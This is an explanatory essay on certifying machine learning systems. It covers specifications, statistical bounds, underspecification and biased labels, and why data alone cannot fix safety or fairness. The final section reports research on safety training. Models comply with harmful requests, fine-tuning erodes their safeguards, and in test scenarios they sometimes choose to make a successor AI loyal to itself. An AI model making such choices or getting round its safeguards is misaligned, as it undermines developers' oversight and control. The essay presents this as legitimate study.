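# Certifying that machine learning systems satisfy constraints, and why training data cannot supply trustworthiness

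## What does it mean to certify a machine learning system?

Certification is the procedure by which a developer, an auditor or an authority decides that there is enough evidence that a product meets requirements set in advance. Aircraft software has gone through this procedure for decades. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples rather than follow written instructions, now score loan applications and brake cars, and regulators want comparable evidence about them. For these systems, the requirements are constraints, which are conditions the system must satisfy, stated separately from the aim of predicting accurately. For example, a lender may require that a higher income never count against an applicant, and a car maker may require that the car stop before an obstacle. Training data rarely contain such conditions, so someone has to specify them.

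In the strict sense, certification means that an outside body confirms in writing that a product, or the way a firm makes it, meets a stated list of requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses this sense, and its review of 217 papers found no method that achieved such certification for machine learning software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, uses the word more loosely, without requiring an outside authority. Practice is still closer to the loose sense. The Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA audits machine learning systems against its own catalogue of requirements, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the resulting certificate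 lies outside any accredited scheme.

### How training produces a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input, for instance 28 facts about a loan applicant, and computes an output, for instance the probability that the applicant will default. The adjustable numbers are its parameters. In a neural network, the type of model that most of this research concerns, they are mainly the weights on the connections between layers of simple arithmetic units, and a network may have a few thousand of them or many billions. The training data are examples with the right answer attached: past applicants, together with the record of who repaid. A loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the right answer. Training is then a search for the parameters that make the average loss small:

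$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $L$ is the loss and $n$ is the number of examples. Statisticians define a model's risk as its expected loss over all the cases it could be given. Nobody can compute the risk, because future cases are not available, so the method minimises the average loss over the available examples instead. This is why it is called empirical risk minimisation.

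The formula's only term measures error, and nothing in it refers to rising incomes or stopping distances. Engineers who want accurate classifications usually minimise a smoother substitute for the error because it is easier to optimise. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, conclude that optimisation alone gives no guarantee about how the finished model will behave in a particular application. A large network may get one input wrong among several that it handles properly.

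### Why software certification does not carry over

Certifying ordinary software relies on tracing code to requirements. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that under DO-178, the aviation software standard (currently DO-178C), developers must link every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Inspectors can then check what any line is for and where the program carries out any requirement. This lets them find code that no requirement calls for, which may hide an unintended function, and requirements that the code doesn't implement.

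This fails for a neural network because of both its code and its requirements. The code consists of multiplications and additions that look much the same whether the network scores loans or finds runways. The behaviour lies in the weights, which a training algorithm sets automatically. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) regard it as practically impossible to match particular weights to particular functions. The requirements are no easier to write, because they would have to specify in sentences what a runway looks like from the air in every light and weather. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes the usual answer as supplying millions of images and hoping that they complete the specification.

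Code coverage also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. DO-178C has developers measure how much of the code their tests exercise, because an untested branch in an ordinary program may hide errors. A neural network has hardly any branches, so a test can run all of its code and still reveal next to nothing about the network. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage.

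*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report as saying that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The statistical part is the step from the requirement to the weights. Once the weights are frozen, a network run without random sampling gives the same output for the same input, as ordinary code does. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network trained in advance and then frozen can meet every objective at level D, mainly because the standard does not require the most detailed tracing at that level, but their argument does not cover functions on which lives depend.

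### The parts of a certificate

If tracing is unavailable, the evidence has to be about the system's behaviour, so we must state precisely which behaviour we mean. A specification is a constraint written precisely enough to check by calculation or measurement. A certificate is checkable evidence that a named system satisfies a specification under stated assumptions. Its author must state five things: the system and its version, the property, the threshold, the range of inputs and the assumptions. The table gives these for two small examples, with illustrative figures for the car.

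| | Loan-scoring model | Braking controller |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | One network with frozen weights | One controller in one software release |
| Property | Predicted risk of default never rises because income rises | The car stops before a stationary obstacle |
| Threshold | No exceptions | A gap of at least 5 metres |
| Range of inputs | Every combination of applicant data between stated minimum and maximum values | Speeds up to 20 metres per second, obstacle at least 55 metres away |
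| Assumptions | The data entered are true; the lender runs the same network that the auditor examined | The sensors detect the obstacle at once; the brakes act within half a second; they slow the car by at least 5 metres per second, every second |

The loan property is an instance of monotonicity, the condition that an output move in only one direction as an input grows. If $f$ is the predicted probability of default and $z$ stands for everything else about the applicant, the specification reads:

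$$\text{income}' \ge \text{income} \;\Rightarrow\; f(\text{income}', z) \le f(\text{income}, z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

(A credit score is scaled the opposite way, so it must not fall.) The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives everyday parallels, such as that a predicted house price should not drop as floor area grows. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu, Han and colleagues applied the loan example to real data. They trained a network of 8,502 parameters on 418,697 records from the lending platform Lending Club and required monotonicity in five features, including annual income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio.

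That ratio shows how easily a specification can miss its purpose. When a real applicant's income rises and their debts stay the same, the ratio falls. A certificate that varied income but held the ratio fixed would cover only applicants whose debts grew in proportion to their income. Liu and colleagues define the property over all five features jointly, so it also covers applicants whose debts stay the same. Joint changes also matter when checking the property. On a set of criminal records, they found a network that appeared monotonic around one person's data when they varied each feature separately, but violated the condition when they varied several together.

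Their loan network classified 65.2% of the test cases correctly. The certificate does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gave every applicant the same score would satisfy the property perfectly.

The car's certificate applies only when its assumptions hold. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 40 more while slowing, so it needs 50 metres, plus the gap of 5. A controller that brakes fully and at once just meets the specification. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, the same car needs 60 metres to stop and hits an obstacle 55 metres away. The certificate would still be correct, because it assumed stronger braking. It also assumes that the car detects the obstacle. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) studies an emergency braking system that does not brake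 at all unless its camera network detects the obstacle.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give a general definition of safety for controllers of this kind in *Closing the Loop*. From every starting state, the system must reach a goal (here, standstill) at some step and must never enter an unsafe state (here, one too near the obstacle). Both conditions are necessary because a car that stops only after the collision satisfies the first, and a car still rolling forward when the analysis ends may satisfy the second.

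In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that a public authority must set the acceptable threshold, such as 5 metres or one failure in a million, before any test begins, because neither the training data nor the engineering can supply it. They compare the threshold to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. They also tie the certificate to a version of the system, so testing starts again after a material update or a change in where the system operates.

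These details distinguish a certificate from a benchmark score, the result on a fixed set of test questions. A score describes typical behaviour on that set, and developers can tune a model to it. A certificate, by contrast, comes with the conditions under which it can fail, as *Controllable AI* (2026) points out. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, uses "certificate" more narrowly to mean a mathematical object, typically a function, whose successful construction shows that a specification holds on a model of the system. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) uses the term this way. Such objects are much easier to check than to find, so an auditor can verify the result without repeating the developer's search. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this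 difference.

### Four kinds of assurance

The strongest evidence is a proof that no input in a stated set breaks the specification. For a two-layer network, Liu and colleagues compute a limit on how steeply the output can move in the forbidden direction anywhere in the input range, and they accept the network only if the output cannot move that way at all. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves that a car following a set of control rules never collides with another car in its lane, however long the trip. The proof assumes a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking force. It covers the rules, and applies to a neural network only if a further check shows that the network obeys them.

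A statistical bound establishes, at a chosen confidence level, that failures are rarer than the threshold among inputs drawn at random from a stated source. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 braking situations and the controller fails in none. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a run with no failures would happen only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). The tester may then report a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that if many testers repeated the procedure on fresh samples, at least 95 in 100 would report a correct bound. The 95% is not the probability that this particular car is safe, and the bound still allows a failure in every few thousand situations. This method is attractive because the tester needs no access to the inside of the model, which a proof usually requires.

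The bound also depends on where the samples come from. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system meets in use and those used to train or test it. Nessler and colleagues give the example of a knife designed for household kitchens, which would have a different chance of failing in a commercial kitchen. Schweighofer and colleagues report that auditors at TÜV AUSTRIA have seen systems trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant for use across Europe. Auditors use the term concept drift for cases where the inputs look the same but the right answers change, as when a recession makes people default on incomes that used to be ample. Such changes affect a proof less. The recession could make the loan model's 65.2% accuracy figure obsolete, but the model would still be monotonic for every applicant within the stated range.

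Enforcement during use ensures that no action outside the permitted set takes effect, provided that the monitor measures the situation correctly and a safe alternative exists. It may leave the network as faulty as before. Prebet and colleagues describe one version in which a fallback controller overrides the network's forbidden action, and another that selects the network's most probable action among the permitted ones.

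Approval of the development process, the most indirect of the four, establishes that the developers followed practices expected to yield a sound product. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, assessed a malware detector in three steps. The training data passed because a search found no samples planted by an attacker, so an authority that inspected only the data would have approved the detector. The training process failed because the developers had used neither of two recommended hardening techniques. When the assessors then sent the detector disguised malware, it caught none.

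Nessler and colleagues want statistical testing to be central to any legal assessment, with documentation and oversight secondary. But the validity of the tests depends on the development process. A statistical bound is worthless if information about the test samples reached the developers or the training data beforehand, and the TÜV AUSTRIA auditors have found images from a single video sequence in both the training and test data. Auditors had to examine how the developers had split the data to find this, because the test score alone would not have revealed it.

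## Why can safety and fairness not be learned from training data alone?

Every certificate needs a specification, which takes work to write. Researchers have raised five objections to the idea that a developer could avoid this work by training a model to closely fit examples that all show safe driving or fair lending. Better data would answer only some of these objections, and collecting more of it would not resolve the rest.

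### A small average loss leaves room for broken rules

As *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024) explains, empirical risk minimisation relies on the average loss on the training examples approximating the expected loss on new cases from the same source. Results such as the law of large numbers limit how far apart the two are likely to be, but this guarantee covers only the average. If a rule matters for one input in 1,000, a classifier that breaks it on every such input loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which a developer comparing accuracy figures will hardly notice.

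*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto for stating requirements before collecting any data, describes two cases in which models often broke known rules. One case, on driving, uses ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the road users and traffic lights in each frame, and each box has labels from a list of 41 for what the thing is, what it is doing and where it is. The dataset also has 243 requirements, written in propositional logic, that state which combinations of labels are possible. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move.

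Researchers trained six advanced video networks on these data. Each network scores every label between 0 and 1 and returns those that score above a threshold the user chooses. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. One network labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. Because the network scores each label separately, applying the threshold can return two labels that exclude each other.

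The 89% includes both predictions that break one harmless requirement and predictions that confuse a traffic signal, so it does not measure how often dangerous errors occur. Some training labels also break the requirements, for instance by marking a vehicle as both approaching and moving away. A network that reproduced its training data perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

In the healthcare case, the models broke a rule that the data could not break. Giunchiglia and colleagues used records of participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes from UK Biobank, a British study of about 500,000 people. They trained models to predict each person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years, and so on up to ten. The risk cannot fall as the period gets longer, because anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six. Yet logistic regression and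 random forests, two older and simpler methods, each gave about 20% of patients a lower risk for a longer period at least once. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, did so for over 99%. Accuracy was a poor guide to these violations, since the random forests scored lowest on the usual performance measure at five years but broke the rule least.

The developers had trained a separate model for each period, so training never compared one period with the next. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each prediction would approach the true risk, and the true risks obey the rule. The objection therefore applies to finite data, which is all any developer has. It doesn't show that the rule is hard to satisfy, and Giunchiglia and colleagues list several ways to build it into a model. They think the direct harm from these particular inconsistencies is probably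 limited.

### The label may measure something else

Unlimited data would help only if the label recorded what mattered. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used commercial product whose label did not do this. American health systems use such products to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, these products score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered it for patients who scored above the 55th.

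Researchers outside a company can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and training target of one such algorithm, together with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe at any given score. This disparity occurred even though the algorithm did not receive race as an input.

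The disparity came from the label, because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and the health systems treated predicted cost as a measure of need. As a forecast of cost, the algorithm passed a common test of fairness, since Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients therefore tended to get lower scores than equally sick White patients, and a more accurate forecast of cost would not have removed the difference.

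To measure the effect, they simulated a correction by replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase comes from this simulated swap, not from a retrained model.

Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to train new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at forecasting expenses. The 3% of patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model. Chicago Booth's *How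 Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Health records exposed the problem by showing that spending understates how sick Black patients are, but they could not show that the programme was meant for the sickest patients rather than the most expensive ones. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme exists partly to save money. Anyone who judges the algorithm biased has first decided that equally sick patients should have an equal claim on the nurses.

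### The same data can call for different verdicts

Even if the label records exactly whether each borrower repaid, the data may not be enough to determine whether a score is fair, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They proposed a fairness condition called equalized odds. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group, and the same must hold among applicants who would default. An auditor can check this knowing only each person's group, score and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call any such test oblivious, because it does not depend on what the applicant's features mean or how they produce the score.

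They then constructed two imaginary worlds that no oblivious test can distinguish. In both, a person's group $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the outcome $Y$ is $+1$ if the person repays and $-1$ if they default.

In the background world, group membership itself predicts repayment:

$$\Pr(Y=y \mid A=a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2ay}}$$

This means 88% of group $+1$ and 12% of group $-1$ repay. The lender can also see each applicant's financial record, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus standard normal noise. By Bayes' rule, the group multiplies the odds of repayment by $e^{2A}$ and the record multiplies them by $e^{2X_2}$. The most accurate score is therefore $R^* = A + X_2$, and an applicant with score $r$ repays with probability $1/(1+e^{-2r})$. A lender who did not record the group could get the same result from a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home.

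In the income world, repayment depends only on income, $X_3$:

$$\Pr(Y=y \mid X_3=x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2yx}}$$

The groups have different incomes, and Hardt and colleagues chose the income distribution within each group to match the distribution of $R^*$ in the background world. Here the most accurate score is income, $R^* = X_3$. Each group's scores therefore have the same distribution as in the background world, and a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both worlds. A complete database of groups, scores and outcomes would look identical in the two worlds.

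The table follows two applicants who both score 0.5.

| | Applicant from group +1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, in both worlds | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of repaying, in both worlds | 73% | 73% |
| Financial record, in the background world | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Income, in the income world | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score adjusted to satisfy equalized odds, in both worlds | −0.5 | 1.5 |

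In the background world, the applicant from group $-1$ needs a financial record two points better to get the same score, which looks like profiling. The adjustment for equalized odds removes this profiling by subtracting $A$, which leaves only the financial record. In the income world, the two applicants have the same income and the same score, which few people would call direct discrimination. The same adjustment ranks one above the other purely because of their groups. Whether the lender should make the adjustment depends on which world it is in, and the lender cannot determine that from the database.

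Recording more features does not help by itself. Hardt and colleagues show that a data set could contain the stand-in for the group, the financial record and income, with income equal to the sum of the other two, and still fit either causal story.

However, the proof covers only data collected by observation, without assumptions about what causes what. Kusner and Loftus (2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) agree that many causal models can produce the same data set, and advise adding experiments and expert knowledge. For example, a researcher could send health professionals two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with ethnicity. In the lending example, an experiment that raised some people's incomes could show whether income itself affects repayment.

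Answering the causal question would still leave a moral question open. Kusner and Loftus point out that an employer who discriminates against disabled people makes it harder for them to repay loans. Some people will think a lender may treat the resulting incomes as given, while others will think it must not pass on the employer's discrimination. They could agree on all the causes and numbers and still disagree about whether the income score is fair.

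### Equally accurate models differ off the test set

Training returns one model, but usually many others would have fitted the data just as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developer kept back for testing. Nothing in such a procedure favours a model with the desired behaviour, so which model it returns depends on chance or convenience.

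D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time $D$ they stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both a disease with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ days and one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$ days. In the model, infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When they fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting program happened to start.

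They then looked for the same problem in full-sized systems. They trained each network several times, changing only details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. After confirming that the copies did equally well on the ordinary test, they gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one property.

Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Any two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs, and on 51% of a set that showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

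Distribution shift explains the fall in average accuracy, since the networks had not trained on such images. But shift alone would make identically trained networks fail in roughly the same way. The copies failed differently, which shows that the training data had not determined how they would behave on these images.

Fairness varied in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version twenty times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. They then measured how much each model relied on gender when it linked "he" or "she" to an occupation, by correlating its preferences with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. A developer could therefore have used a model that relied less on the stereotype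 without losing accuracy, but could not have identified it from the ordinary test.

The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance could explain this for most of the skin types checked, and the researchers describe the one apparent exception as exploratory.

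This problem also affects simple models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genes. Each score used a different selection from groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied much more on people outside this population.

Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Later work has focused on how this affects individuals. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), randomness in training raised ambiguity, the share of cases that receive conflicting predictions, to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Some sources of randomness produced much less disagreement than others. *Resolving Predictive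 Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes an applicant whom one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate model would approve. The lender can hardly justify the refusal by pointing to accuracy. Explaining the model's reasoning does not settle the matter either, because, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

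If many models are equally accurate, some of them may satisfy a constraint with no loss of accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites methods that search among such models for less discriminatory ones. However, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites a finding that imposing fairness between groups can make decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

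Stress tests consist of data, so the right additional data could remove the ambiguity. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the search for such a test as finding the smallest intervention on which two models with the same fit disagree. But a developer has to know which property to test. D'Amour and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes because they already thought that a model should not rely on them.

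### Behaviour does not fix the values behind it

A more ambitious plan, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to have the system infer what people want from what they do. The system learns a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. It can then pursue that reward in situations where it has no human example to copy. But people make mistakes, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their values.

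Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by an unknown reward function $R$ and an unknown planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly in every situation, so further observation could add nothing.

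Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. A second construction reverses a person's values. For any planner $p$, define the opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A driver who always brakes for pedestrians may want to avoid hitting them and be acting sensibly. But a driver who wanted to hit them, and was confused enough to always do what would best prevent it, would behave the same way.

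Nobody would believe the second account, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the same evidence, gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the reversed account is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

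Other absurd accounts are probably even simpler. In one, the person values nothing and just happens to behave as $\pi$ describes. Its program needs little beyond a description of $\pi$, which any account must be able to generate anyway. A realistic account has to include the size and form of each human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd account.

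Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The compatibility theorem has a complete proof. The simplicity results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The claim that any realistic account must be more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence from psychology and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The difficulty disappears for a system that only imitates people, since all the accounts predict the same behaviour. It matters when a system pursues the inferred reward, because a system that competently pursued the reversed reward would aim for the pedestrians.

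Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a few modest assumptions about how people plan and what they value may be enough to infer what they want, with data supplying the rest. People judge what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper mentions an early attempt at this approach, in which the model first assumes that a person chooses sensibly apart from random errors, then adjusts to the person's systematic errors.

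This may well work, and if it did, the practical problem would be much smaller. But values still could not be learned from data alone, because the assumptions have to come from somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as a reasonable choice. They compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case without a further premise.

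### Data as evidence about a constraint

Fitting a model to data does not ensure that the model satisfies a constraint, even if every training example obeys it. Data also cannot determine which constraint the model should satisfy, though they can provide evidence once someone has asked a definite question. Crash records can show how many collisions a minimum gap of 5 metres would have prevented, but not how many collisions are acceptable. Loan records can show that a model gave one group worse scores than another with the same repayment history, but more records would not settle whether the lender is obliged to give the two groups equal scores.

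Someone must still choose the constraint even after collecting people's opinions. A survey could establish that 80% of the public want equally sick patients to have equal access to care, and an authority might sensibly adopt that as its standard. But the authority would still have decided that the public's view should be binding, and whose views to count. Similarly, a developer who selects or relabels training examples to reflect a constraint has already chosen that constraint.

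## Can better training data supply the missing property?

Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, routinely use training data to teach safe behaviour. A chatbot declines to help build a weapon largely because its training included examples of declining. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, because developers who choose their data are not limited to what ordinary data contain.

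Developers can intervene at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using sample conversations, comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

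### Deleting dangerous knowledge

The simplest intervention is to remove from the training data what the model should not learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used another model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The stricter of their two filters dropped any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

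The researchers measured what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Resistance to fine-tuning matters for models whose weights anyone can download and alter.

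However, the filter removed only memorised knowledge, and the models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

They also did not have to decide which knowledge was dangerous, because they used the existing benchmark as their target. They acknowledge that a real developer would have to make this decision about material with both good and bad uses. A developer would face the same decision with a method that Anthropic described in July 2026, which confines dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that can be switched on or off.

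### Teaching conduct through text

Deletion works less well for conduct than for facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave every model the same kind of safety post-training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

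| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus mildly harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of requests based on the worst text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags that flag unsafe passages | 8.4% |

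The model trained only on harmless text did worse than the one trained on the raw web. Maini and colleagues suggest that the first model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtering succeeded, suggest that the results differ because a precise fact appears in few documents and can be removed by deleting them, whereas a tendency to comply with requests does not depend on any particular document.

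Before the mathematics training, all the models seemed about equally safe. A developer who tested them then would have had no reason to prefer the better ones, just as ordinary accuracy tests could not distinguish the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the text about AI in the training data. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model prompted to act as an AI assistant may imitate those systems. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked each one to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers or to itself. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered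 this to 31%. Keeping the discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the added documents still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

The benefit persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model with the added documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them. But each figure comes from a single training run, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

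A larger follow-up was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on AI documents mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents using software tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

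OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of AI behaviour more prominent. If so, the documents' topic mattered more than their recommendations. The experiment used only 340 million tokens of such text, and the researchers say more text, or a different kind, might work better.

### How a human choice becomes an example

Preference data are the most common way of turning a judgement about conduct into training material. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model $r$, which gives a score to each answer $y$ to a request $x$, so that score differences predict the annotators' choices:

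$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The formula does not define "better". Annotators who value tact would mark the same pairs differently from annotators who value bluntness. The two groups would produce different reward models, and each model could fit its own data perfectly.

Developers therefore write the standard down in a constitution, a document that describes how a model should behave. Constitutions vary greatly in precision. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) points out that an instruction to be helpful and honest cannot settle how to classify a particular conversation. Its document on harassment is over 300 lines long, and each rule settles some borderline case that would otherwise be unclear. A language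 model reads the whole document before labelling each conversation, so that the label depends on the document rather than on an annotator's views.

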